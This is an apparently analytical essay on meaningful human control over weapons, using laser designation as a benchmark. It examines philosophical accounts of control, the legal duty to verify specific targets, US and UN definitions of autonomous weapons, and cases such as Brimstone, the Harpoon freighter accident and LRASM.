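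Horowitz and Scharre derive their conditions from the weapons that armed forces already use. People must make informed, conscious decisions. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must give them effective control over its use. A properly run attack with a laser designator meets all three conditions, but their method almost guarantees this, since Horowitz and Scharre set aside any definition that would exclude weapons now in uncontroversial use. Meeting the conditions is therefore weak evidence that designation should be the standard for other weapons. In a statement to the UN talks, CNAS (2015) acknowledged that describing how people control existing weapons does not show whether the concept is useful or whether states should adopt it.

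Horowitz and Scharre are right about aborting an attack when the flight is short. If a bomb falls for 20 seconds, the controller's last look at the target is hardly out of date when the bomb lands. Their comparison with a rock is much less convincing for a weapon that circles for nine hours, during which a convoy can leave and a school bus can arrive. The important factor seems to be how old the last human judgement is at impact. Either a way to abort or a short flight can keep that judgement up to date.

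Roff and Moyes come close to this view. Their elements of control include a person starting the process while the information they are acting on is still relevant. They also include a chance of timely intervention, but "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it could do. The other elements are predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and accountability. Designation does well on most of these. It is weakest on transparency, because the soldier sees the crosshairs and not the laser spot, and on intervention in the last few seconds.

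Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, approach the problem through the philosophy of moral responsibility. Their first condition, "tracking", requires people and machines together to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. They test this by asking what would happen if the facts were different, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. One such test is whether the system would register children at the target and change its behaviour, and whether it would also register their absence.

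The attack from the ridge easily meets the tracking condition before release, because a soldier who sees children can call for an abort. After release, the soldier has less and less power to shift the point of impact, so tracking weakens as the bomb falls. Only the soldier can respond to the presence of children, since the seeker responds only to light. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. The seeker also responds to a stand-in for its target, but a person is watching and keeps the light on the truck.

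Their other condition is "tracing". At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A trained controller meets this condition. So would a commander who knowingly orders a strike on a truck full of flour, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable conduct.

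Neither condition requires anyone to have thought about this particular truck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that current machines could start attacks unsupervised in a messy environment and still meet both conditions. But they accept that a person can be in control from a distance in space and time, and they leave open whether a highly autonomous future weapon could meet them. Someone who accepts their account can therefore agree that designation provides meaningful control and still reject the first premise of the four-step argument.

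### A soldier who knows nothing about the target

Suppose the soldier reached the ridge ten minutes ago and doesn't know what the depot is for. A commander radios an order to keep the laser on the truck beside the water tower. The soldier obeys, and the bomb hits the truck. The laser, the seeker and the bomb work exactly as they did in the original attack. Did anybody have meaningful control over this attack?

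The soldier had causal control, since without the beam the bomb would probably have missed. But the soldier resembles a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on, which is Horowitz and Scharre's example of control that isn't "meaningful". The important difference is that the soldier's signal comes from another human, who may know a great deal about the truck. Horowitz and Scharre accept this division of labour. Each person answers for their own part and nobody needs the complete picture, although relying on others "does not mean blind trust or abrogating moral judgment".

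If the commander has watched the truck for hours through an aircraft's camera and knows what it is carrying, the attack relies on the commander's judgement, and the soldier mostly contributes skill in aiming the laser. A motorised mount that followed the commander's cursor could replace the soldier without any loss of judgement about the cargo. But the attack would lose a second observer, who may be the only person able to see a family walking up to the truck.

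Now suppose a second truck pulls in beside the water tower just before the soldier looks, and the soldier marks the nearer one, which is the wrong one. The commander ordered the strike knowing only about the other truck, and the soldier marked this one without knowing anything about it, so nobody's judgement was about the truck that the bomb destroyed. This is the clearest counterexample to the second premise in its original form. To catch this kind of mistake, the US rule on correlation has the controller confirm that everyone has found the same target. The main value of designation is that it applies a judgement to one particular object, and this depends on people talking to each other as well as on the laser.

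The accounts disagree about how far people can share control. Sharkey would let either a commander or an operator deliberate, provided that person is aware of the situation at the time of the attack. Roff and Moyes require control at the tactical level, so an order from a distant headquarters that morning to destroy the depot's trucks wouldn't be enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini give humans three roles: preventing harm when a weapon malfunctions, bearing criminal responsibility, and ensuring that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. They don't say that one person must fill all three, so the soldier might be best placed to notice a malfunction, while the commander makes the decision and is responsible for it.

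Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are stricter here, because they require the same person to understand the weapon and recognise their own responsibility. Suppose the soldier knows that laser light may spill onto the brick wall behind the truck but thinks the commander is responsible for the consequences. The commander accepts responsibility but believes that laser-guided bombs never miss. Neither of them meets both conditions for tracing, so on this account the attack isn't under meaningful human control.

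Their strictness seems right about the target as well as the weapon. People in a chain can divide up the watching, pointing and releasing, but they can't together make a judgement that none of them has made individually. In the version with one truck, the commander has most of the control, because the commander knows what the truck is and has described it well enough for the soldier to find it. The soldier's smaller share is the view from the ridge and the duty to report what can be seen from there.

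## A specific target or a category of targets: the law and the official definitions

The four-step argument based on laser designation starts from the claim that human judgement must apply to the thing actually attacked. That claim rests mainly on the law on attacks. How strongly the law supports it depends on the difference between an order to attack a specific target and an order to attack a category of targets.

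A specific target is one that somebody has singled out. For example, an officer sees a rocket launcher under some trees on a camera feed and orders a crew to destroy it. Another officer, who knows only that the enemy hides launchers in a certain valley, sends a weapon to destroy any launcher it finds there. The second officer has chosen a category of targets and may never have seen any of the launchers in it.

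Adding detail doesn't turn a category into a specific target. The second officer could list the model, the number of wheels and the heat of the engine and still have no particular launcher in mind. If the valley holds two identical launchers, a weapon could hit the wrong one only under the first officer's order.

This difference also determines who selects the target. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starts from the everyday meaning of selecting, which is choosing between alternatives by some criterion. An order to destroy that launcher leaves no alternatives. The weapon may have to recognise the launcher, but if it does, it carries out a person's choice. With an order to destroy any launcher, the alternatives are whatever is in the valley when the weapon arrives, and nobody has chosen between them until the weapon finds a match.

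### Selection in stages

People do part of the selecting even when they use an autonomous weapon. Sari shows this by tracing how a target is handled under NATO doctrine. For a planned attack, NATO's governing council first approves the types of target that staff may consider, such as rocket artillery. Analysts find individual launchers, describe them and assess how much each one matters to the enemy. Other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and recent. A validation review covers whether a particular launcher is a lawful target, and the force commander approves a ranked list. Just before the attack, the crew must make a "positive identification", confirming that the object in front of them is the launcher on the list. When a launcher turns up unexpectedly, a single team may run the same checks in quick succession.

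Before an officer sends a weapon to search the valley, people have already chosen launchers as a type of target and concluded that launchers are military. The weapon then finds an object, compares it with the target profile and attacks if it matches. So Sari is right that the machine doesn't do all the selecting, but it does select the particular launcher. In an attack with a laser designator, a person makes that selection by pointing the laser at the target.

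### What the duty to verify requires

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military. Sari divides this duty into four elements:

1. **Information gathering.** Somebody collects evidence about the object and its surroundings, for example from a drone's camera.
2. **Reliability assessment.** Somebody judges how good the evidence is. A photograph from two days ago says little about where a launcher is now.
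3. **Legal characterisation.** Somebody decides whether the object, given those facts, is a military objective that the law allows them to attack.
4. **Individuation.** Somebody confirms that the object about to be struck is the one that the evidence and the legal decision were about.

In close air support, the controller's correlation check does much of the work of individuation.

Sari argues that the duty applies to the particular object the weapon will strike. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives may still not know whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He bases this reading on the treaty's phrase "the objectives to be attacked" and on its drafting history, which goes back to a 1958 text that required attackers to make sure that objectives were "duly identified".

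Courts have taken the same approach. After the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not accept a mere assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the Dragomir Milošević case, the tribunal's appeal judges held that the general character of a zone did not justify attacks within it. Under Danish and Norwegian military manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty. Norwegian forces must also identify a person again after losing sight of them.

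These cases are strong evidence against an attacker who relies only on an area or a type of target. They are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because the attackers were human and the judges never had to decide whether a machine's match can count as verification.

Attackers have a duty to make an effort, but not to guarantee a result. At the conference that negotiated the protocol, delegates rejected a draft that would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military. States still disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Britain gives a possible civilian the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Sari doubts that any fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on the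 danger of a misidentification. Somebody has to choose a numerical threshold for a weapon that searches by itself, whereas a human officer can leave the question open.

Sari's main conclusion is that the officer can't completely fulfil the duty to verify the target when activating the weapon, because there is no particular launcher to verify yet. The officer can settle the legal status of launchers as a class and can gather and test a good deal of information about the valley, but nobody can confirm the identity of an object that the weapon hasn't found.

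The same reasoning applies to proportionality. The harm to expect from destroying a launcher depends on where it is and what is next to it, so nobody can finish that assessment before the weapon has found its target either. Sari sees three ways to deal with this:

- The weapon can send its information back to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack down.
- The weapon can make the assessment itself, but lawyers almost all agree that current AI can't make the value judgements involved.
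- Engineers can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which would rule out many attacks. Avoiding all damage to civilian property would be especially difficult, since few valleys are without a barn or a fence.

### Two ways to divide the work

The machine's share of the verification depends on the weapon. Sari compares two arrangements based on real Israeli products. The first is modelled on the Harpy, which matches the radar signals it detects against a stored library. The second borrows from the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera and machine-learning software. The crew normally assigns each bomb a particular target, but Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for both air-defence vehicles and mobile artillery, ranks what it finds and divides its attack among those targets.

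| Element | Weapon modelled on the Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People compile the library of radar signals; the weapon listens for emissions | People build the target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Reliability assessment | People set the required confidence; the weapon tests each signal against it | People set the required confidence; the weapon tests each object against it |
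| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that these radars are military | People decide before launch that these vehicles are military |
| Individuation | The weapon picks one radar by its signal and attacks at once | The weapon picks one vehicle by learned features and tracks it until impact |

With both the Harpy and the camera-guided weapon, people decide the legal status of the target category and the weapon picks the individual target. But Sari thinks the machine's share of the decision is much larger with the camera-guided weapon. The Harpy recognises a radar by the same hostile emission that puts it in the category. The camera-guided weapon relies on visual features that stand in for "enemy artillery", so its reliability depends on how well those features match the legal category. It must also track the right vehicle from detection to impact. If the software adjusts its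 own profiles as it learns, it may begin to change the legal category that people fixed in advance.

Sari's contrast is sound, though it slightly overstates the Harpy's ability to identify targets. A signal identifies a type of radar, but not necessarily who is operating it. If the enemy's neighbour has bought the same model, the weapon needs a geographic boundary as well as a library of radar signals.

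### Must people finish before launch?

The ICRC takes a different view of timing in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues*. By Sari's account, the ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks but holds that decisions about whether an attack is lawful "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must make those decisions beforehand, assessing every strike the weapon might carry out over the whole area and for the whole time it is active, and allowing for foreseeable changes.

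Sari objects that technical and legal tasks can't be cleanly separated. A machine that matches an object to a profile at a set level of confidence is already gathering information and assessing its reliability, both of which are part of the legal duty. His more important objection is that people can't single out a target that nobody has found. If the law reserves every part of verification to humans, no autonomous weapon could ever comply, and neither the ICRC nor most states believe that. If the law lets machines do part of it, the ICRC must give up the claim that machines may never make legal assessments.

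The ICRC could argue that if an officer can establish that everything the weapon could match in the valley over the next half hour is an enemy launcher, then whichever object it strikes will be a lawful target. But the officer hasn't checked every object the weapon could match. The judgement has to cover vehicles that nobody has seen, including ones that drive into the valley later, as well as the weapon's own errors.

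The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows how quickly such a judgement can go out of date. In its example, a civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers, then returns to its normal route before the weapon strikes. Tanks and military radars rarely change status like this, which is one reason the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Verifying a category in advance is plausible for warships in an empty sea, but much less so for vehicles in a farming valley. Even at sea, nobody would have verified the particular ship that the weapon sank, which is hard to reconcile with the case law on specific targets.

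Sari's own solution is to let the machine verify targets. Article 57 addresses people who plan or decide upon attacks, but he finds no limit in it on the means they may use. If people can verify a target with more confidence than the machine, as a rule they must do so, because the duty is to do everything feasible. But if waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage, the machine may perform all four elements, as long as it meets the required level of certainty and the benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

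The duty to check the target depends heavily on the word "feasible". An army that builds a weapon without a radio link makes it impossible for a person to check the target. If feasibility is judged only at the moment of attack, the army's own design choice would excuse the missing check. States could close this gap by applying the duty to the weapon's design as well as to each attack.

Neither position fully supports the claim that a human must judge the thing actually attacked. Sari reads the law as requiring a judgement about that thing, though not always by a human. The ICRC insists on human judgement but allows people to make it in advance about everything the weapon might strike. Some writers require a human judgement about the specific target. Richard Moyes of Article 36, whom Sari quotes, argues that a machine may not attack a military objective "without human legal judgement and control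 being applied" to that specific objective at that time. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go further and conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful. Most states disagree with them, so anyone who holds that a human must judge the thing actually attacked needs a moral argument or a new rule in addition to Article 57.

### The American line

The US Department of Defense distinguishes between specific targets and categories of targets when it classifies its weapons. It issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023, and Sari was still citing the 2023 version in August 2026. The directive separates autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, which are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. According to the Congressional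 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles that attack targets people have identified.

The laser-guided bomb is in neither class. The 2023 directive, which CNAS (2023) reproduces, excludes munitions that the operator guides manually and gives laser-guided and wire-guided ones as examples. In effect, the department treats these weapons as needing no policy on autonomy. "Manually" is a loose description of a bomb that moves its own fins, but it correctly emphasizes the person holding the beam.

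The 2012 version, as Gubrud describes it, requires three senior officials to certify an autonomous weapon, but not a semi-autonomous one, before development and again before troops receive it. The department can waive this requirement for an urgent military need.

Gubrud objects that a semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical capability of an autonomous one, including the ability to search for, identify, rank and attack targets. The operator only has to "select" the target, and can do so before sending the weapon to search for it. The directive defined selection as a "determination" that one target or a specific group should be attacked, but didn't explain how an operator makes a target specific. If a human only has to nominate the target, Gubrud writes, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon classed a new anti-ship missile that searches for its ship as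 semi-autonomous, and officials didn't answer when Gubrud asked about its status.

Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 directive, and Horowitz replied by rewording the definition so that a human must have "decided" that the targets are to be engaged. Gubrud rightly found that this clarified very little, because a person can also decide to engage "any launcher in this valley". Scharre and Horowitz also pointed to a German torpedo from the Second World War that homed in on the noise of a ship's propellers. If weapons like that are autonomous, they argued, "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud answered that the concern is about future weapons, which is true but doesn't tell us which weapons count as autonomous.

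A better reply is that the operator has really selected the target if the weapon is unlikely to find anything else that fits the target description. In a 2025 paper that Sari quotes, the United States describes lock-on after launch similarly, saying that the operator fires when they expect the seeker to find the intended target. Simple arithmetic shows how long that expectation can last.

Suppose an operator sees a launcher that can drive at 15 metres a second across open ground, and fires a weapon that takes one minute to arrive. The launcher can be anywhere within this distance of its old position:

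15 metres per second × 60 seconds = 900 metres

A circle with that radius covers about 2.5 square kilometres. If there is one similar vehicle for every 10 square kilometres, the weapon can expect to find 0.25 others in the circle, so the launcher it finds is probably the right one. Now suppose the weapon takes 20 minutes to arrive:

15 metres per second × 1,200 seconds = 18,000 metres

The circle now covers about 1,000 square kilometres and contains about 100 similar vehicles. The time has grown 20-fold and the area 400-fold. The operator still has one launcher in mind, but unless the weapon can tell it apart from the others, the order has become "any launcher in this area". Roads would slow this growth, because they limit where the launcher can go.

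This reply supports a distinction between specific targets and categories, but not the way the directive draws it. The directive's definition depends on what the weapon "is intended" to engage, and that intention can stay the same while the circle grows. Gubrud calls the boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons fuzzy, but he himself relies on the distinction between specific targets and categories, since his proposed treaty would never permit an autonomous weapon to "seek generic target classes".

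### "Identify", "select", "and", "or"

Governments have fought over the same boundary in the expert group that meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Sari traces how the group has listed the functions that make a weapon autonomous:

| Text | Functions that the weapon performs without human intervention |
|---|---|
| 2019 report | "identification, selection or engagement" |
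| August 2024 draft | "identify, select and engage", or support for these tasks |
| November 2024 draft | "identify and/or select, and engage" |
| May 2025 draft | "select and engage" |
| December 2025 and June 2026 drafts | "identify, select, and engage" |

If the definition joins the functions with "or", a weapon counts as autonomous when it performs any one of them by itself. That could include a homing missile that a crew fires at a ship they have chosen, because the missile carries out the engagement alone. If the definition uses "and", the weapon must perform all the functions by itself, so a state could avoid the definition by leaving one of them to a person who approves whatever the machine proposes.

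States that wanted "and" said they didn't want to regulate weapons already in lawful use, while states that preferred "and/or" feared loopholes. In 2025 some supporters of "and" cited the 2019 report, although its text has "or". The United States and several allies used both in the same draft articles in 2023, with "and" in the preamble and "or" in a later article.

The quarrel over "identify" was harder to follow because delegates meant different things by the word. Sari counts five meanings:

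- detecting that something is there
- confirming that an object is the one somebody chose
- matching an object to a target profile
- building the profile before launch
- classifying an object as a lawful target

"Identify" can mean confirming that an object is the chosen target, which requires a specific target, or matching an object to a profile, which requires only a category. A definition that lists the word without saying which meaning applies obscures the most important difference. In September 2025 the group discussed wording that would have settled on profile matching, but the drafters had dropped it by December. The ICRC had proposed bringing "identify" back, although in 2015 it had treated identification as part of selection. The experts spent two years on whether to include the word. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* remarks that they paid little attention to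 what selecting a target means.

Sari would return to "select and engage" and let "select" cover the whole process from finding candidate targets to approving one. States would then have to ask which parts people perform and which the machine performs. This makes it harder to escape the definition by relabelling a single step, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of nominal approval, because a person who presses a button without thinking has still intervened.

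### Paragraph 25 and the exclusion for specific targets

Every autonomous weapon works within limits that people have set, so a government could argue that people choose its targets. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the expert group, officially abbreviated GGE on LAWS, closed that loophole in December 2025. Under this text, a system can still count as autonomous even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". But a person also sets the parameters for a missile aimed at one known ship, so this wording alone does not distinguish such a missile from an autonomous weapon.

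In March 2026 the drafters added an exclusion. By June, Sari reports, it applied whenever the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack determine its "specific target or group of targets". The person who chooses the target therefore doesn't have to be the one who fires.

The phrase "group of targets" was still risky because, if all the launchers in a valley count as a group, the exclusion would cover almost every weapon the definition was meant to capture. Before the final session, the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, suggested adding "specific" before "group" as well. One delegation told the session that this "might make it more precise", according to a United Nations transcript.

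On the last day, before the group adopted the paragraph, the Chair stated his understanding of it for the record. He said that a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified", and that the exclusion doesn't apply if the system determines which objects to attack within a category or class. He invited comments, and the United Nations transcript records no objection. That transcript was generated automatically, however, and the authoritative text is the final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

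Under the Chair's reading, "that launcher" is a specific target and "any launcher in this valley" is a category. A formation is harder to classify. Suppose staff watch six launchers drive past in a column and send a weapon to destroy three of them. The column is a specific group, so the exclusion applies, yet nobody has chosen which three. Because people have looked at all six, the choice left to the weapon is fairly small. It becomes larger if some civilian lorries join the column in a town before the weapon arrives.

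The Chair also said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The American directive, by contrast, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" for targets that an operator selected.

Capability and the exclusion can lead to different classifications, though. For example, a crew might use a weapon that can search a valley for launchers to attack one launcher they are watching. The weapon's capability would make it autonomous, but the crew's choice of a single target would exclude it. The Chair asked delegations to read the sentences together, which doesn't settle which one prevails. The crew's choice seems the better guide for rules about a particular attack, but capability matters more for rules about testing, because the next crew may send the same weapon after any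 launcher it can find.

### Two more years of talks

The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group asked the Review Conference, a meeting of the convention's parties that November, to endorse the text and decide how work should continue.

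Governments drew different conclusions from the report. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria wanted to use it as the basis for negotiating a treaty and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting. Turkey had already stated for the record that it considered paragraph 25 descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

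Before the Review Conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations. The proposal failed, and the conference ended on 21 November with only an agreement to keep talking until 2028. According to ABC News, activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. Paragraph 25 so far creates no treaty obligation as a result, and governments can still change how it distinguishes a specific group from a class.

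## Weapons that search for a target after launch

Under the UN expert group's definition, a weapon is not autonomous if people have determined its specific target. This is easy to check when a soldier is pointing a laser at a truck, but harder when a missile leaves the aircraft before its sensors can detect any target, then finds one by comparing radar, heat or radio signals with rules that engineers wrote by hand. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. Comparing each of them with a laser-guided weapon raises three questions: what replaces the laser spot, who chose the object that the weapon hits, and whether anyone can still withdraw that choice.

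### Brimstone before the laser

Britain's Brimstone missile, which the RAF modified for Afghanistan, is the best-documented case. It dates from the Cold War, when NATO expected to face tens of thousands of Soviet armoured vehicles. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, the RAF wanted a missile that could find tanks without anyone holding a laser on them, so that a fast jet could fire and turn away. The designers started from the American Hellfire and replaced its laser seeker with a small radar. The missile entered service in March 2005, long after the Soviet threat had gone.

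The radar's wavelength is about three millimetres, short enough to give a detailed image. According to Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, software compares the image with a library of stored targets. The software can tell a tank from a truck, a building or a tree, and it rejects anything that doesn't match. The weapon uses this comparison, instead of a laser spot, to identify its target.

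Before launch, the crew limits where the missile may look by entering a position and three distances. At the first distance the missile starts searching, so it can cross friendly troops without looking for targets among them. At the second it stops searching, and at the third it destroys itself. A crew firing several missiles also needs to keep them from all hitting the same tank. Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, lists three patterns of attack:

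- **Point:** all the missiles search the same area.
- **Column:** three or six missiles each take a different vehicle according to its place in the line.
- **Area:** three to twelve missiles each search a different patch of ground.

In the column setting, a crew that assigns a missile to the third vehicle is choosing a position in the line rather than a particular vehicle. If a vehicle ahead pulls over, a different one becomes the third.

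In direct mode, the pilot picks a target through the aircraft's sight before firing, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. In indirect mode, the crew may never see the target, and the missile selects a vehicle inside the search area. Mulholland listed a data link among future improvements, so the crew of the original missile evidently had no way to abort the attack after launch.

The missile did well in trials in 2005. Mulholland reports 21 hits from 22 shots, and Think Defence reports 30 from 31 in California that October. These results show that the radar could find armoured vehicles on a test range, but not how it would perform around civilian traffic.

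### Why the RAF added a laser

In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents drove the same kinds of vehicles as civilians. According to Defense Media Network, a school bus full of children looks much like a pickup full of insurgents on radar. The rules of engagement required a person to stay "in the loop" and watch the attack until impact. A crew that fired a radar-guided Brimstone could have watched the attack but not intervened.

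The example of the bus may exaggerate the radar's weakness. A 2014 New York Times article, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, says Brimstone can tell tanks, cars and buses apart. But even a radar that never confused a bus with a pickup would not have been enough, because a pickup's shape doesn't show who is in it. A person can at least look for weapons, watch where the driver goes, or ask troops on the ground.

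In 2007 the Ministry of Defence ordered an urgent modification. Engineers fitted a small laser seeker behind a window in the missile's nose, and "Dual Mode" Brimstone entered service in December 2008. The crew can choose between three modes in the cockpit:

- radar alone, as in the original missile
- laser alone
- laser and radar together

The combined mode is for fast vehicles that an operator would struggle to keep a laser on. CSIS describes a 2013 test in which a later version used laser guidance to pick up a target moving at 70 miles an hour, then switched to radar for the final approach. A person indicates the vehicle with the laser before the radar takes over, but there is some risk that the radar will then track a different vehicle.

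Developing the original Brimstone missile cost £370 million, and the dual-mode version, which added laser guidance, cost only about £10 million more, according to a parliamentary answer that Think Defence reproduces. The manufacturer had already suggested a laser-guided Brimstone in 2000, but the ministry had not taken it up.

Human control was one reason for the change. Another was that the RAF lacked a small guided weapon for buildings and other targets without armour, which a laser can mark as easily as a tank. The concern about control was real, though. FlightGlobal reported in 2008 that the radar seeker and fire-and-forget mode had been a problem for military planners since the missile entered service.

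### The salvo at Sebha

The RAF kept the radar-only mode and used it in Libya in 2011. Until then, crews there and in Afghanistan had fired Brimstones one at a time with laser guidance, according to a British government news story, *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011). On 15 September, two Tornado aircraft attacked a large concentration of Gaddafi's armoured vehicles that NATO had located near the desert town of Sebha. They fired about two dozen missiles, using radar to guide each one to a separate vehicle. According to Lake's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success*, the first aircraft fired six, the second fired twelve, and the first then fired six more. Another account, which Think Defence quotes, puts the total at 22.

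The government reported seven or eight vehicles on fire and thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged others. CSIS notes that nobody reported collateral damage. But the government's statement came out the next day, before the RAF had finished assessing the results, and left about two thirds of the missiles unaccounted for. The success rate usually quoted for Brimstone in Libya, 98 per cent of more than 120 missiles, seems to describe mostly laser-guided shots, so it doesn't show how many of these missiles hit their targets.

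At Sebha, people chose which group of vehicles to attack, and the missiles selected individual vehicles within it. The flight was probably short as well. The original Brimstone's range is usually given as 8 kilometres, which a missile travelling at the speed of sound covers in about 24 seconds.

Later versions of Brimstone have kept the autonomous mode. Experts believe that Britain supplied the first version to Ukraine. In The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, called it the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war up to that point, because it can find and destroy vehicles in a grid that its operators assign. Britain also sent a newer version, which, according to Forces News' *Brimstone 2*, can pick a target from a stored list or follow a laser. Neither report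 establishes which mode Ukrainian crews used. In October 2026 the ministry said that clearances were in place for using Brimstone 3 on Protector, a remotely piloted aircraft.

The Brimstone case shows that an air force with a working autonomous missile can find it unusable among civilians, and that letting a person mark the target with a laser can make it usable there. The RAF did fire Brimstones without a laser once it had found armour in the desert, so the case doesn't show that Britain considers such missiles unacceptable. It is also weak evidence about the law, because governments can have political or military reasons to make rules of engagement stricter than the law.

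### A search area with one target in it

Lock-on after launch also works without a laser. The missile flies to roughly where a chosen ship or vehicle is expected to be and switches on its seeker there. Because no laser spot marks the target, the search area has to be narrow enough to single it out.

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, uses the term "acquisition basket" for the region in which a missile's seeker can find something to home in on. A lock-on-after-launch missile counts as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the basket contains only targets an operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile, and it would be much harder to justify if they fired the missile carelessly into a busy shipping lane.

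The American Harpoon anti-ship missile follows preset waypoints, then turns on its radar to search for the target near its estimated position. The missile's short flight gives the target little time to move, according to Naval Gazing, a website about warships. In December 1988, a US Navy jet fired an unarmed Harpoon at a hulk during an exercise off Hawaii. The seeker instead homed in on an Indian freighter, the *Jagvivek*, and the impact killed a crewman. The Navy said the jet had fired "close enough to the path of the merchant vessel" for the seeker to home in on it (Deseret News, *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1*, 1988).

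*Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) gives both sides' accounts. The Navy said the freighter was in restricted waters. Its captain replied that he was following a course the Navy had given him, and that he had received word he was clear of the danger area 40 minutes before the impact. Whoever was right, the procedures for keeping other ships out of the basket had failed. Nothing in the Navy's explanation points to a fault in the missile. Because the crew had chosen the hulk as the target, everyone could at least recognise that hitting the freighter was a mistake.

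Gubrud counts all such missiles as autonomous and wants a treaty to list the types it allows. Its drafters would still have to decide how large a search area to permit.

### Searching a strip 500 metres wide

Suppose a crew sees a truck carrying a rocket launcher on a straight road and then loses sight of it. Two minutes later, a missile starts searching for it in a strip 500 metres wide that runs along the road. The truck can drive at 15 metres a second, and the crew doesn't know which way it went. To be sure of including it, the strip must reach this far in each direction:

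15 metres per second × 120 seconds = 1,800 metres

The strip is therefore 3.6 kilometres long and covers 1.8 square kilometres. Now suppose there is, on average, one other vehicle per square kilometre that the seeker can't tell from the truck. The strip will contain 1.8 of these lookalikes on average. If they are scattered at random and the missile is equally likely to hit any vehicle that matches, the chance that it hits the right truck is:

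*P* = (1 − *e*^(−*n*)) / *n*

Here *n* is the average number of lookalikes in the strip, and *e* is about 2.718. With *n* = 1.8, the chance is 46 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing the speed, delay or traffic.

| Truck's speed | Delay | Lookalikes per square kilometre | Average number in the strip | Chance of hitting the chosen truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 2 minutes | 0.1 | 0.18 | 92% |
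| 15 m/s | 2 minutes | 1 | 1.8 | 46% |
| 15 m/s | 2 minutes | 10 | 18 | 6% |
| 5 m/s | 2 minutes | 1 | 0.6 | 75% |
| 15 m/s | 20 seconds | 1 | 0.3 | 86% |
| 15 m/s | 10 minutes | 1 | 9 | 11% |

If the missile has a 92 per cent chance of hitting the truck the crew chose, "the target I chose" is a fair description of what it will hit, with some risk of error. If the chance is only 6 per cent, the crew has ordered an attack on any truck of that kind near the road, whatever they intended. There is no obvious point between the two at which the description becomes false.

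The calculation also assumes that the truck stays on the road. If it turns off at a right angle, it can leave the strip in 17 seconds, and then any vehicle the missile hits will be the wrong one. The chance that the strip contains at least one lookalike is 16 per cent if the average is 0.18, and 83 per cent if the average is 1.8. A narrower strip would contain fewer lookalikes, but the truck could leave it sooner.

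None of this affects a soldier with a laser who keeps the truck in sight.

### LRASM

Gubrud asked officials about the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM). *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) describes a 2013 test of the missile off southern California. Pilots aboard a bomber directed it for the first half of its flight. The missile then cut communication, selected one of three ships without human oversight, and struck an unmanned freighter.

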